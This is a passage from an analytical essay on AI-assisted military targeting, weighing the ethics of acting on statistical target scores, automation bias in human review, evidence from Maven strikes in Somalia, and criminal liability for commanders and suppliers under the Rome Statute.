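Scores do worse on this test. If Christo delivered bread to the base, he would phone people there and pass its cameras just as a soldier would. Changing phones is even weaker evidence, since it is reportedly common among civilians in wartime. An intercepted message ordering Christo to move ammunition would be much stronger evidence, because nobody would be likely to send it to the baker's driver. An army could ask what else would produce each feature its software uses, given the current conditions of the war.

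Enoch and his co-authors also connect their test with incentives. If a court will hold a spectator liable whether or not he pays, he has less reason to pay. The problem is worse in war, because a civilian whose score would be just as high if he stayed out of the fighting cannot protect himself by staying out, even though doing so entitles him to legal protection.

Other philosophers think that the organisers fail because nobody can know from the figures that this spectator climbed the fence. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million does not know before the draw that it will lose, even though it would be sensible to bet that it will. On this view, an officer with a perfectly calibrated score of 90 knows that there is a 90 per cent chance that Christo is a soldier, but not that he is one. A score of 99 would not give him that knowledge either, so if he must know that Christo is a soldier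 before he may kill him, no threshold is high enough by itself.

Martin Smith, another philosopher, argues that if the witness turns out to be wrong, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie, whereas no explanation is needed if the spectator turns out to have paid, because everyone knew that some people had. Similarly, an army that has measured an error rate of one in ten needs no explanation when it learns that Christo was a civilian.

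### Whether all intelligence is statistical

The obvious reply is that armies always act on probabilities. Informants lie and drone operators misread what they see. Schmitt and Schauss mention a person digging beside a road, who may be planting a bomb. Wolf notes that even a uniform is a proxy. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's armed forces, and his uniform only makes that very probable. On this view, if a soldier may shoot someone because of his uniform, an officer may act on an equally reliable score.

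The reply works against anyone who divides evidence neatly into statistical and individual kinds, since a witness's testimony counts as evidence only because people like her are usually right about such things. It is a weaker defence of scores, because wearing a uniform passes the tests that changing phones fails. Soldiers wear uniforms because they are soldiers, and civilians can avoid being mistaken for soldiers by not wearing them. A man who stops being a soldier also stops wearing his uniform, but his phone may still contain his old contacts.

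Evidence from a separate source can also make an attacker more certain than a score alone. If a marked man is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, the odds are nine to one. Suppose an officer then finds that he shows a sign ten times as common among fighters as among civilians. If the sign is independent of the score within each group, the odds rise to 90 to one, or about 99 per cent. If it comes from the same phone records as the score, the odds may hardly rise. This is a practical reason to demand another kind of evidence, even if the philosophers' worries about knowledge are mistaken.

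Some of the unease about the gatecrashers may not carry over to war. A court that finds the spectator liable accuses him of cheating, and it seems wrong to accuse someone because of what other people did. Attackers can kill a soldier without blaming him. But being killed is much worse than having to pay for a rodeo seat, and the lack of blame hardly gives a civilian less reason to care about the quality of the evidence.

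The case against acting on a score alone is strongest when the target poses no immediate threat and there is time to look for other evidence. In an emergency, soldiers may have to act on whatever evidence they have, as they would with an uncertain report from an informant.

### Whether any error rate is acceptable

The usual argument for accepting an error rate is that if a country may fight a just war, it has to fight with the information it can get. Every method of finding the enemy sometimes picks out the wrong person, so demanding no errors would amount to demanding that the country surrender.

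This is right, but it does not support any particular error rate. Necessity excuses only errors that the army could not reasonably have avoided. If a week of checking would cut the rate from 10 per cent to 5, half of the errors are unnecessary, even if everyone had agreed that 10 per cent was acceptable. The permissible rate should fall when better information is available. It might rise when the danger is greater, as long as it still meets a minimum standard such as Haque's. A commander who treats 10 per cent as an allowance has no reason to look for improvements once his error rate is below it.

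Someone who argues from rights goes further and rejects the idea of an acceptable rate. Christo has a right not to be killed, and the fact that nine of the other ten people on the page were soldiers does not justify killing him. It would be too strict to say that nobody may knowingly run any risk of killing him, since that would also forbid ambulances from driving fast. A more plausible version allows some risks but holds that each person exposed to them is owed a justification beyond the overall success of the policy. The army would have to explain why it thought this man was a soldier, what danger he seemed to pose and why it could not find out more. If it could say only that his score exceeded seven, it would be giving his family very little justification.

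Perhaps the army could justify the policy on the grounds that people would have accepted it before anyone knew whom the software would mark. People accept roads and vaccines on roughly these terms, because each person expects to benefit and the risk is small. In the invented territory, each civilian has about a one in 417 chance of being marked by mistake at the strict threshold. Some people might accept that risk to be rid of an armed group that terrorised them.

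But the figure leaves out most of the danger. If the army bombed all 23,328 marked people at home, and each bomb killed two civilian relatives, 48,984 civilians would die. That is about one civilian in twenty, if the relatives were all adults. Far fewer people would accept this risk, and those who did would probably still ask the army to strike marked people somewhere other than at home.

The danger is also unevenly spread. A woman whom the staff would remove from the list as an obvious error runs little risk of being targeted, but a young man with a cousin in the enemy army may run a high risk. He knows these facts about himself, and he would have reason to accept the policy only if he did not.

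A comparison with roads fails mainly because of who benefits. Most people are both drivers and pedestrians, so the people at risk from traffic also benefit from it. When an army scores the residents of an enemy town, the residents bear nearly all the risk, and much of the benefit goes to the army's own soldiers and civilians. People living under an occupation might accept considerable danger from an army coming to free them, as some French people presumably did when Free French pilots bombed factories near their homes. Residents who expect nothing from the attackers' victory don't have that reason to accept the danger. They might still prefer a careful scoring system to indiscriminate bombing, but that preference doesn't mean they consent to being attacked.

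## Whether fewer errors than human analysts would justify the errors that remain

Armies misidentified people before they had targeting software. A defender of scoring systems can accept every criticism of their error rates and still argue that they should be compared with the human analysts who would otherwise choose the targets. If those analysts are exhausted and make more mistakes, an army that gives up the software will kill more civilians.

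### The case for the software

Set out in steps, the defence runs as follows:

1. A scoring system misidentifies people less often, per decision, than the tired or vengeful people who would otherwise choose the targets.
2. Everything else that affects civilians stays the same, including the number of strikes.
3. People still review the software's choices and catch some of its mistakes.
4. An army may therefore use the system, and perhaps ought to.

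B. relied on the first step when he told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. John Thorne, an American air force officer, made a fuller case before the current wars in *Warriors and War Algorithms* (2020). He argued that AI can help soldiers identify targets and foresee the harm a strike will do, and that an analyst working with such software is ethically preferable to one without it. He cites Lucas Kunce, a Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian who seemed to be throwing a grenade but was holding a shoe. One of his Marines shot a young girl in a car that the unit took for a bomb.

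People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Software might have prevented some of these failures. But Kunce's Marines had only moments to decide and thought they were under attack, while staff who score a whole population from phone records face no such emergency. Their task is also different, so a program that can tell a shoe from a grenade may be useless for telling a baker's driver from a soldier.

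### Errors per decision

A fair comparison would give the same names to the software and to analysts working without it, then check both sets of judgements against independent evidence of who each person was. No such test seems to have been published for a targeting system used in war. Lavender has a reported accuracy of 90 per cent, but there is no comparable figure for names that Israeli analysts chose without it. Khan and Gopal found that one in five coalition air strikes in northern Iraq killed civilians, but that figure includes bystanders, so it does not show how often analysts misidentified targets.

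The figures for Maven do not help much either. Kahn and her co-authors report that an American army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison shows a large saving of labour, but not how often either group picked the wrong target. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites a book in which the journalist Katrina Manson writes that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10. Those models are years out of date, and spotting a vehicle is a different task from deciding whether its driver is a fighter.

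The claim that software makes fewer errors than human analysts is more believable for narrow, tedious work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software that searches the area around a proposed target for entries on the American no-strike list, which records certain civilian sites around the world. The software won't skip that search, as a tired officer might on his fortieth target of the day, but it will still miss a school that nobody has put on the list.

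The software may well make fewer errors per decision than human analysts in some tasks, but nobody outside the armies concerned can currently show that it does when picking fighters out of a civilian population.

### The volume effect

An army that halves its error rate but more than doubles its strikes will misidentify more people than before. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 50 targets, and 20 per cent of them, or 10 people, are civilians. If a scoring system with half that error rate produces 500 targets and the army strikes them all, 50 of the people it strikes are civilians.

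Bystanders make the comparison worse. The table assumes that each strike kills two of them.

| | Targets struck | Fighters killed | Misidentified people killed | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, 20% error | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Scoring system, 10% error | 500 | 450 | 50 | 1,000 |

The analysts' strikes kill 110 civilians. Deaths from the scoring system's strikes would pass that total at the 53rd strike. When most of the dead are bystanders, halving the error rate therefore allows very few extra strikes before civilian deaths exceed the analysts' total.

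Armies buy the software in large part for its speed and scale, so the second premise fails in the cases that matter most, even though the software doesn't force an army to strike more often. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with a system that produces 50 a day. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on enemy forces, and armies have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes out of moral or practical restraint and sometimes because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that removing this limit on capacity with software pushes armies towards the most destruction the law allows. Even if the system never misidentified anyone, bystanders would still die in the additional strikes.

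Shereshevsky says that he and Shany have considered one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. The law might presume a strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed limit, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He admits that a high-value target would be hard to define and that the rule might encourage the other side to hide among civilians.

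The table also gives the defender a good argument. Strikes guided by the scoring system kill more than ten times as many fighters as the analysts' strikes do, and they kill 2.3 civilians per fighter rather than 2.75. If killing those fighters ends the war sooner, the larger total might be worth accepting. But that defence depends on what the extra strikes achieve, which the error rate doesn't measure. The army still has to explain why killing 410 more fighters was worth killing 940 more civilians. Without Lavender, the Israeli army might likewise have left most junior militants alone, in which case the alternative to strikes with a 10 per cent error rate was no strikes.

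A bleaker reply is that a government determined to bomb will do so even without such software. Shereshevsky considers it possible that, in a bitter urban war, an army without the software would strike as widely as its staff could manage and choose its targets less carefully. If so, the software could save lives even while the list of targets grows. He stresses that the argument about restraint is theoretical and that only empirical research can settle the question.

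### Somalia before and after Maven

The nearest thing to a test comes from Somalia, where the American military began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the counts:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
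| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. If they had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike for about 19. Nothing in these figures suggests that strikes became more discriminating.

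None of this shows that Maven caused the deaths. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. A retired American brigadier general told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have made strikes more frequent and deadlier, even without software.

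The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strict and loose rules, which further complicates the comparison. To isolate Maven's effect, a researcher would want to compare strikes with and without it under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible", according to the investigation.

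Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a fair answer to anyone who presents Maven as a proven protection for civilians. The same figures do not show that it increased harm either. Palantir, which supplies the system, told the investigators that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but testing that claim would require a count of errors.

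One case shows how better detection can add a victim. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat says he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The military rejected his claim. If he is telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people were wrong about who was in it, and nobody would have fired at it without the software.

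### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The third premise requires reviewers to disagree with the software when it is wrong. Researchers can test whether people do this by giving them bad advice, and the results vary widely.

In two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 558 people act as drone operators. Each participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

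When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. The effect did not depend much on how likeable the machine was, since participants still reversed their answer in 65 per cent of disagreements with a version that gave its verdicts only in a text box.

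Other experiments find far less deference. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide within 7 or 10 seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. Familiarity with AI seems to increase people's trust in it at first and then reduce it. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew most.

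Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials analysed, including those where the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, so if the cadets' training explains the difference, it helped them resist bad advice without making them more likely to accept good advice.

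In the Australian study *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets video clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops with a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The cadets apparently trusted their own eyes, and neither correct nor wrong labels made a detectable difference. This result is a problem for both defenders and critics of such software.

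Much of this variation probably depends on whether people could check the advice for themselves. The Australian cadets could see the rifle or the phone. In the aircraft trials that Kahn and colleagues analysed for errors, the picture contained enough information to work out the answer. Holbrook's participants had only an uncertain memory of a symbol that had disappeared, and most of them gave it up when a machine contradicted it. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways, but it fits what each of them found. If it is right, analysts would probably struggle to catch a scoring system's errors, because they cannot see from a file like Christo's whether he is a soldier.

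In the largest military study, however, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many bystanders were likely to die. More detailed information removed the difference. For the study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and complains that legal scholars have assumed it without testing.

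He has a point about the assumption. But being reluctant to approve strikes doesn't make a reviewer better at detecting bad ones. A reviewer who rejects one recommendation in five at random is averse to the algorithm, but the names he approves contain the same share of civilians as the original list. Explanations that make people more willing to approve strikes help only if the recommendations are right. A reader who went through the paper's tables noted, in a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, replacing a vengeful analyst with software does not remove vengeance from the process as long as a vengeful officer approves the software's recommendations.

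The experiment also differed from the work B. described, because participants had no superior shouting for more targets and nobody had told them to treat a recommendation as an order. Kahn and colleagues recognise that procedures that tell staff to trust software too much would cause errors even if no individual was biased. They also doubt that Lavender's operators had only seconds for each name, and think that its use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the people who set the threshold were more to blame for the errors than hurried reviewers were, but the number of errors would be the same.

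*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, adds little to the defence. No participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, but people who defer to a machine without noticing would not mention it.

The first and third premises are also in tension. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a system wrongly marks 20 of every 100 people and wary reviewers catch half of those errors, leaving 10. If a better system wrongly marks only 10, but reviewers have learned to trust it and catch just one, 9 errors remain, so halving the software's error rate has spared one person.

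Speed makes matters worse. *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council by McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), warns that AI produces targets faster than people can validate them. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that time pressure, limited attention and opaque software together marginalise the person who formally decides.

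### What a brief check adds

How much a check is worth depends on how many of the wrong names it can catch. The officers in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a junior target, to confirm that he was a man. In the invented population, the strict list contains 21,000 fighters and 2,328 civilians. Suppose that all the fighters are men and so are 90 per cent of the wrongly marked civilians, which is plausible for software that learns from the records of male militants. The check removes 233 women and leaves 2,095 civilian men. Precision becomes

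21,000 ÷ (21,000 + 2,095) ≈ 0.909,

so it has risen from 90.0 to 90.9 per cent.

The check is worth doing because it removed 233 women from the list. But an officer who says that a human reviewed every name would give a misleading impression, because the check was bound to miss nine out of ten errors. To raise precision from 90 to 95 per cent, reviewers would have to catch just over half of the wrong names without rejecting any fighters. To reach 99 per cent, they would have to catch about nine in ten.

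Reviewing the whole list at 20 seconds per name takes about 130 hours. Spending an hour on each name would take 100 analysts, working ten-hour days, a little over three weeks. That is a lot of work, and some fighters would move in the meantime. But a modern army could manage it in a war that lasts for months, and the analysts could begin with the people they most wanted to strike. The extra time would be worthwhile only if they used it to look for evidence that the software had not already counted.

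A weak check can even do harm if commanders overestimate it. A commander who believes reviewers will catch most mistakes has less reason to worry about lowering the threshold. If the reviewers only confirm that each target is male, the civilian men added by the lower threshold will stay on the list.

### The people whom the better system kills

Suppose all the premises hold, and a new system cuts the number of misidentified people killed from 100 to 50 while the numbers of strikes, fighters killed and bystanders killed stay the same. An army that is going to carry out those strikes should use the system, since the old method would kill 50 more people for no gain.

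A system that makes fewer errors than human analysts is the better of the two methods, but this doesn't justify the army in carrying out the strikes, because both methods may still be too unreliable to kill people with. Similarly, a drunk man who is going to drive home ought to take the emptier road, but doing so doesn't make it acceptable for him to drive.

The 50 people whom the new system misidentifies might not be among the 100 whom the analysts would have misidentified. An analyst who knew the town might have recognised Christo as the man who delivers the bread. His family could say that he would be alive if the army had kept its old method. The defender can answer that the old method would have killed other people, whose families would have had the same complaint. The defender can also argue that nobody is entitled to a method that is safer for him but misidentifies twice as many people.

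That answer is persuasive if the new system makes everyone safer, but fewer total errors can still leave some people in more danger. If the analysts' 100 errors fall evenly on the territory's 970,000 civilians, each civilian has a 1 in 9,700 chance of being a victim. If the software's 50 errors all fall on 10,000 civilians who have relatives in the enemy army, their chance rises to 1 in 200, almost fifty times what it was. Human errors cluster too, since an angry soldier may see an enemy in every young man. An army would have to find out which civilians its software tends to mark before telling those civilians that the software had made them safer.

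The comparison with tired analysts also leaves out a third option, using the software to rule out names that people have proposed. Take the 50 names from the earlier example, of whom 40 are fighters and 10 are civilians. Suppose the software, working from different evidence, flags 6 of the civilians and 4 of the fighters as doubtful, and the army strikes only the rest. It kills 36 fighters and 4 civilians, an error rate of 10 per cent. The system that produced 500 targets had the same error rate but misidentified 50 people. If Christo was one of those 50, his family could fairly ask why the army used its software to find more men to kill rather than to rule out doubtful targets.

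## When knowingly accepting errors is a crime

An army can break the law of war without any of its officers committing a crime. If the officers who struck Christo could have waited for a translator, their state violated its duty to verify targets and may owe his family compensation. But a court can convict an officer only if his conduct fits the definition of a crime and he had the state of mind the crime requires. Failing to verify a target is not in itself a crime under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

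### Degrees of fault

Criminal codes in the English-speaking world often use the four mental states that Simons lists. The table applies them to a commander who lowers a threshold.

| Degree of fault | The commander's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants more civilians to die |
| Knowledge | He does not want it, but is practically certain that more civilians will die |
| Recklessness | He is aware of a serious and unjustified risk to civilians and goes ahead |
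| Negligence | He overlooks a risk that a reasonable commander would have noticed |

Many other legal systems use a category called dolus eventualis. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) defines it as foreseeing that harm is possible and accepting that risk, which makes it similar to recklessness.

These categories differ from the philosophers' distinction between intended and foreseen harm. Criminal law often treats a result as intended if the person was practically certain it would happen. By that standard, the tactical bomber intends the deaths of the children in the hospital. That does not automatically make him a war criminal, because the law has a separate crime for attacks that kill bystanders.

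### The Rome Statute

Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. Article 8(2)(b)(iv) covers launching an attack knowing that it will cause incidental civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage anticipated. The words "clearly" and "overall" do not appear in the ordinary rule of proportionality, so an attack can violate that rule without being a crime.

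*The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* (Corn, 2024) points out that the law almost always defines such crimes by conduct rather than result, so an officer who fires at people he knows to be civilians is guilty even if he misses. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Opinio Juris, 2022) notes that the parallel crimes in Additional Protocol I, however, require death or serious injury. Defining the crimes by conduct could help a commander who learns that a list is unreliable and lets the strikes continue, because it seems that a person can commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime is defined by a result.

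Article 30 makes intent and knowledge the default mental element. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". He knows of a circumstance, such as the victim being a civilian, if he is aware that it exists. ICC judges have taken "ordinary course of events" to mean virtual certainty. According to Justice in Conflict, the judges in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, confirmed that recklessness and dolus eventualis are not enough.

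Under article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it removes the required mental element. This is generous to defendants, because an officer who sincerely believes that Christo is a soldier is not aware of attacking a civilian, even if the belief is careless. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, suggest that the issue is whether an officer who relied on faulty AI intelligence made a reasonable mistake. Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable, though judges may doubt that anyone sincerely held an absurd belief.

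### The Galić judgment

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2003 and later raised his sentence from 20 years to life. The tribunal took its definition of the crime from Additional Protocol I, which prohibits "wilfully" attacking civilians, and held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. If the victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

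The ICC does not have to follow this judgment, and its statute uses "intentionally" instead of "wilfully". The tribunal was dealing with a campaign against a city's residents, so it had no reason to consider how large an error rate makes an attack reckless.

### One target at 90 per cent

Suppose an officer approves a strike on Christo, who has a well-calibrated score of 90. The officer means to attack Christo but is aware only of a one in ten chance that he is a civilian. The Rome Statute requires awareness that he is a civilian, so the officer has not committed the crime. The officer would probably be innocent under *Galić* too, since a reasonable person could believe that Christo was a combatant. The answer might change if the officer knew of evidence that undermined the score, such as a report that Christo had given his phone to his brother.

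The two standards lead to different results when the odds are worse. In the invented example, the looser threshold added 8,432 people, of whom only 36 per cent were fighters. If an officer knows this and has no other evidence about a man from that group, he can hardly claim to reasonably believe that the man is a combatant, so *Galić* supports a conviction. A strict reading of article 30 may not, because a 64 per cent chance that the man is a civilian falls well short of certainty. The officer has made no mistake of fact, since his odds are correct, but the prosecution must still prove that he was aware of attacking a civilian. That reading is hard to defend if it would let someone strike people one at a time, knowing that most of them are civilians.

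The choice of standard could also matter for the school in Minab. If the planners sincerely believed it was part of a naval base, article 32 would protect them even if they had been careless. Under a test like the one in *Galić*, a court would ask whether a reasonable planner could have believed this after alerts that the intelligence was old. If the planners did make that mistake, the *Galić* test gives more support than article 32 to the United Nations mission's conclusion that the strike was a war crime.

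### A list of a thousand

A commander who approves strikes on a thousand people identified with 90 per cent precision expects about a hundred of them to be civilians. If that precision was estimated from a reliable sample, he is virtually certain that his forces will attack civilians, though he doesn't know which of the thousand they are.

Ignorance of a victim's identity is not usually a defence. The soldier who shoots all ten hooded men knows that he is shooting a captive, even if he can't tell which man it is. In its 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese rebel leader, the ICC said that the crime of attacking civilians can include attacking a whole area if the attacker is aware that civilians are there. A prosecutor could argue that attacking everyone on a list is similar.

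The defence would answer that each strike is a separate attack. The commander knows only that any one man is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, and the other 999 names do not change that. The defence could add that a commander who uses a scored list is at least trying to distinguish civilians from fighters, even if poorly, whereas someone who fires at a whole area is not.

The defence can also argue that article 8(2)(b)(iv) would be pointless if knowing that civilians would die were enough for a conviction under 8(2)(b)(i). Every commander who accepted the deaths of a few bystanders would then be guilty, even if those deaths were proportionate. This is a good argument about bystanders, but it doesn't apply to people misidentified as targets, because the attacks are directed at them.

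The prosecution's greatest difficulty is that its theory would also condemn very careful commanders, since even they can be practically certain of making some errors over a long war. A court would be unlikely to call a commander a war criminal for that knowledge alone. So under the Rome Statute, knowing that some people on a list are civilians is probably not enough to convict a commander if nobody knows which ones. Evidence that the commander had stopped trying to find out who the civilians were would strengthen the case.

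Recklessness deals with this better because it depends on whether the risk was justified. A court could convict a commander who lowers the threshold to fill a quota and acquit one who uses a strict threshold, checks samples and investigates errors. The commander with the list of a thousand would fall somewhere between them, depending on how urgent the strikes were and whether he could have checked further. But judges would have to decide how much risk is too much. Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that states have not agreed on an acceptable error rate even for autonomous weapons, so commanders could not easily predict what a court would decide.

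Prosecutors might do better with article 8(2)(b)(iv) when strikes on homes kill many bystanders, because those deaths are often nearly certain. They would still have to prove that the expected harm was clearly excessive. Under the court's Elements of Crimes, which help judges interpret the statute, the accused must also have made this value judgement. An officer who sincerely thought 15 deaths acceptable for one junior militant, perhaps because his superiors had set that limit, may therefore escape conviction.

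The killing of the hundred misidentified people might not fit either crime. A court might hold that the commander did not intentionally direct attacks against civilians, because he was not aware that any particular target was a civilian. It might also hold that the deaths were not incidental, because the people killed were the targets.

### Bo on taking risks

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, argues for a broader reading of the crime of attacking civilians. On her reading, the crime can cover indiscriminate attacks in which people use semi-autonomous weapons or rely on AI to choose targets, if the attacker acted with dolus eventualis or recklessness.

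She doubts that this would produce many convictions. According to *New publication*, the Asser Institute's summary of the article, even these lower standards would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes what people perceive and think about. A person is reckless only if he is aware of the risk he is taking. An analyst who trusts the software and spends 20 seconds on each name may never consider that a particular man could be a civilian, so automation bias could help to acquit the analyst. It would help a commander less if he had read the results of a sample, since he would know the error rate.

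Bo's later article answers Kevin Jon Heller, who argued that autonomous weapons would create no new problem if they left no more deaths unpunished than human soldiers' mistakes already do. Bo replies that the existing failure to punish such deaths isn't inevitable. She attributes it partly to a legal framework aimed mainly at intended harm and partly to governments' lack of will to address unintended harm. She also asks whether officials use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole targeting system. Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats each death as an isolated accident, but prosecutors must still prove what a particular defendant knew.

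When prosecutors do look for someone to charge, they may choose the person using the machine. In *Are Programmers In or Out of Control*, Bo describes a tendency to hold the users of autonomous vehicles responsible rather than the programmers. In 2019, for example, prosecutors dropped their criminal investigation of Uber, a year after one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

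### Treating software as a subordinate or an accomplice

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to solve the problem by adapting two existing doctrines. One is command responsibility, under which a military commander can be guilty if he failed to act when he knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence is much easier to prove than virtual certainty. Scharf and Bazzy would treat a scoring system as the commander's "digital subordinate", which he must test, monitor and correct much as he would train and supervise soldiers. They would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders, because those people influence which targets the system selects.

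Command responsibility makes a commander answer for crimes committed by other people. Software has no intent and so cannot commit a crime, as Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept. If the analyst also lacked the required state of mind, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. The Rome Statute also requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy, and treating software as a "digital subordinate" looks very much like an analogy.

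Their second doctrine is accessory liability. The ICC convicted Katanga in 2014 as an accessory to an attack on the village of Bogoro, because he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group that carried it out, including by supplying weapons. Scharf and Bazzy argue that a commander or developer who knowingly contributes to a dangerously unreliable system could be guilty in a similar way, with the software as an unindicted "digital co-perpetrator". But the attackers at Bogoro meant to attack civilians, and Katanga knew it. When an army relies on a bad list, nobody may intend to attack civilians. *Katanga* supports convicting people who took no part in the killing, but it does not support convicting someone who was only aware of a risk.

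Scharf and Bazzy are more convincing when they reject strict liability, which would convict people without proof of fault. They say it would require amending the ICC's statute and negotiating a new treaty, and that states could weaken the law of war if it were reopened. Chatham House also sees the gravity of the label "international crime" as a reason against liability without fault.

They also hope that accessory liability would stop commanders and developers from staying ignorant of how their systems work. But if a conviction requires knowledge, it could encourage them to stay ignorant. A commander who has a sample of the target list checked creates evidence that he knew about the civilians on it, while one who refuses can plead ignorance. A recklessness standard would reduce the advantage of refusing, because someone who turns down an easy check on a list of people to be killed is probably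 aware that he is taking a risk.

### Companies that supply targeting systems

The ICC can try only people, so it could prosecute a company's executives or engineers but not the company itself. Rosa Villar Orero discusses their potential liability in *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), on the ICRC's law blog. Their liability matters more than it did for older weapons because suppliers may stay involved during the fighting. *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that many AI products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinements while an army is using them. Some armies will also lack the expertise to manage them alone. Unlike a rifle maker, which seldom learns whom its customers shoot, a company that keeps adjusting a scoring system may see how often the system is wrong.

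A supplier could be an accessory under two parts of article 25. Article 25(3)(c) covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who wants only to be paid, or who hopes the system will spare civilians, does not have that purpose. Article 25(3)(d)(ii) covers someone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. Rethinking SLIC's *An Arms Trade Case at the International Criminal Court* argues that lawyers should therefore stop stretching the meaning of "purpose" and accept that knowledge is enough under the second provision. That seems right for someone who sells weapons to a militia he knows is planning a massacre.

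Guilt is less clear for an engineer who lowers a threshold at an army's request, knowing that most of the people this adds to the target list are civilians. She can be an accessory only if the officers who use the list commit a crime, so her guilt depends on theirs, which is unsettled. The case against her would be much stronger if the army had told her that it wanted to find civilian homes to destroy in order to frighten the population.

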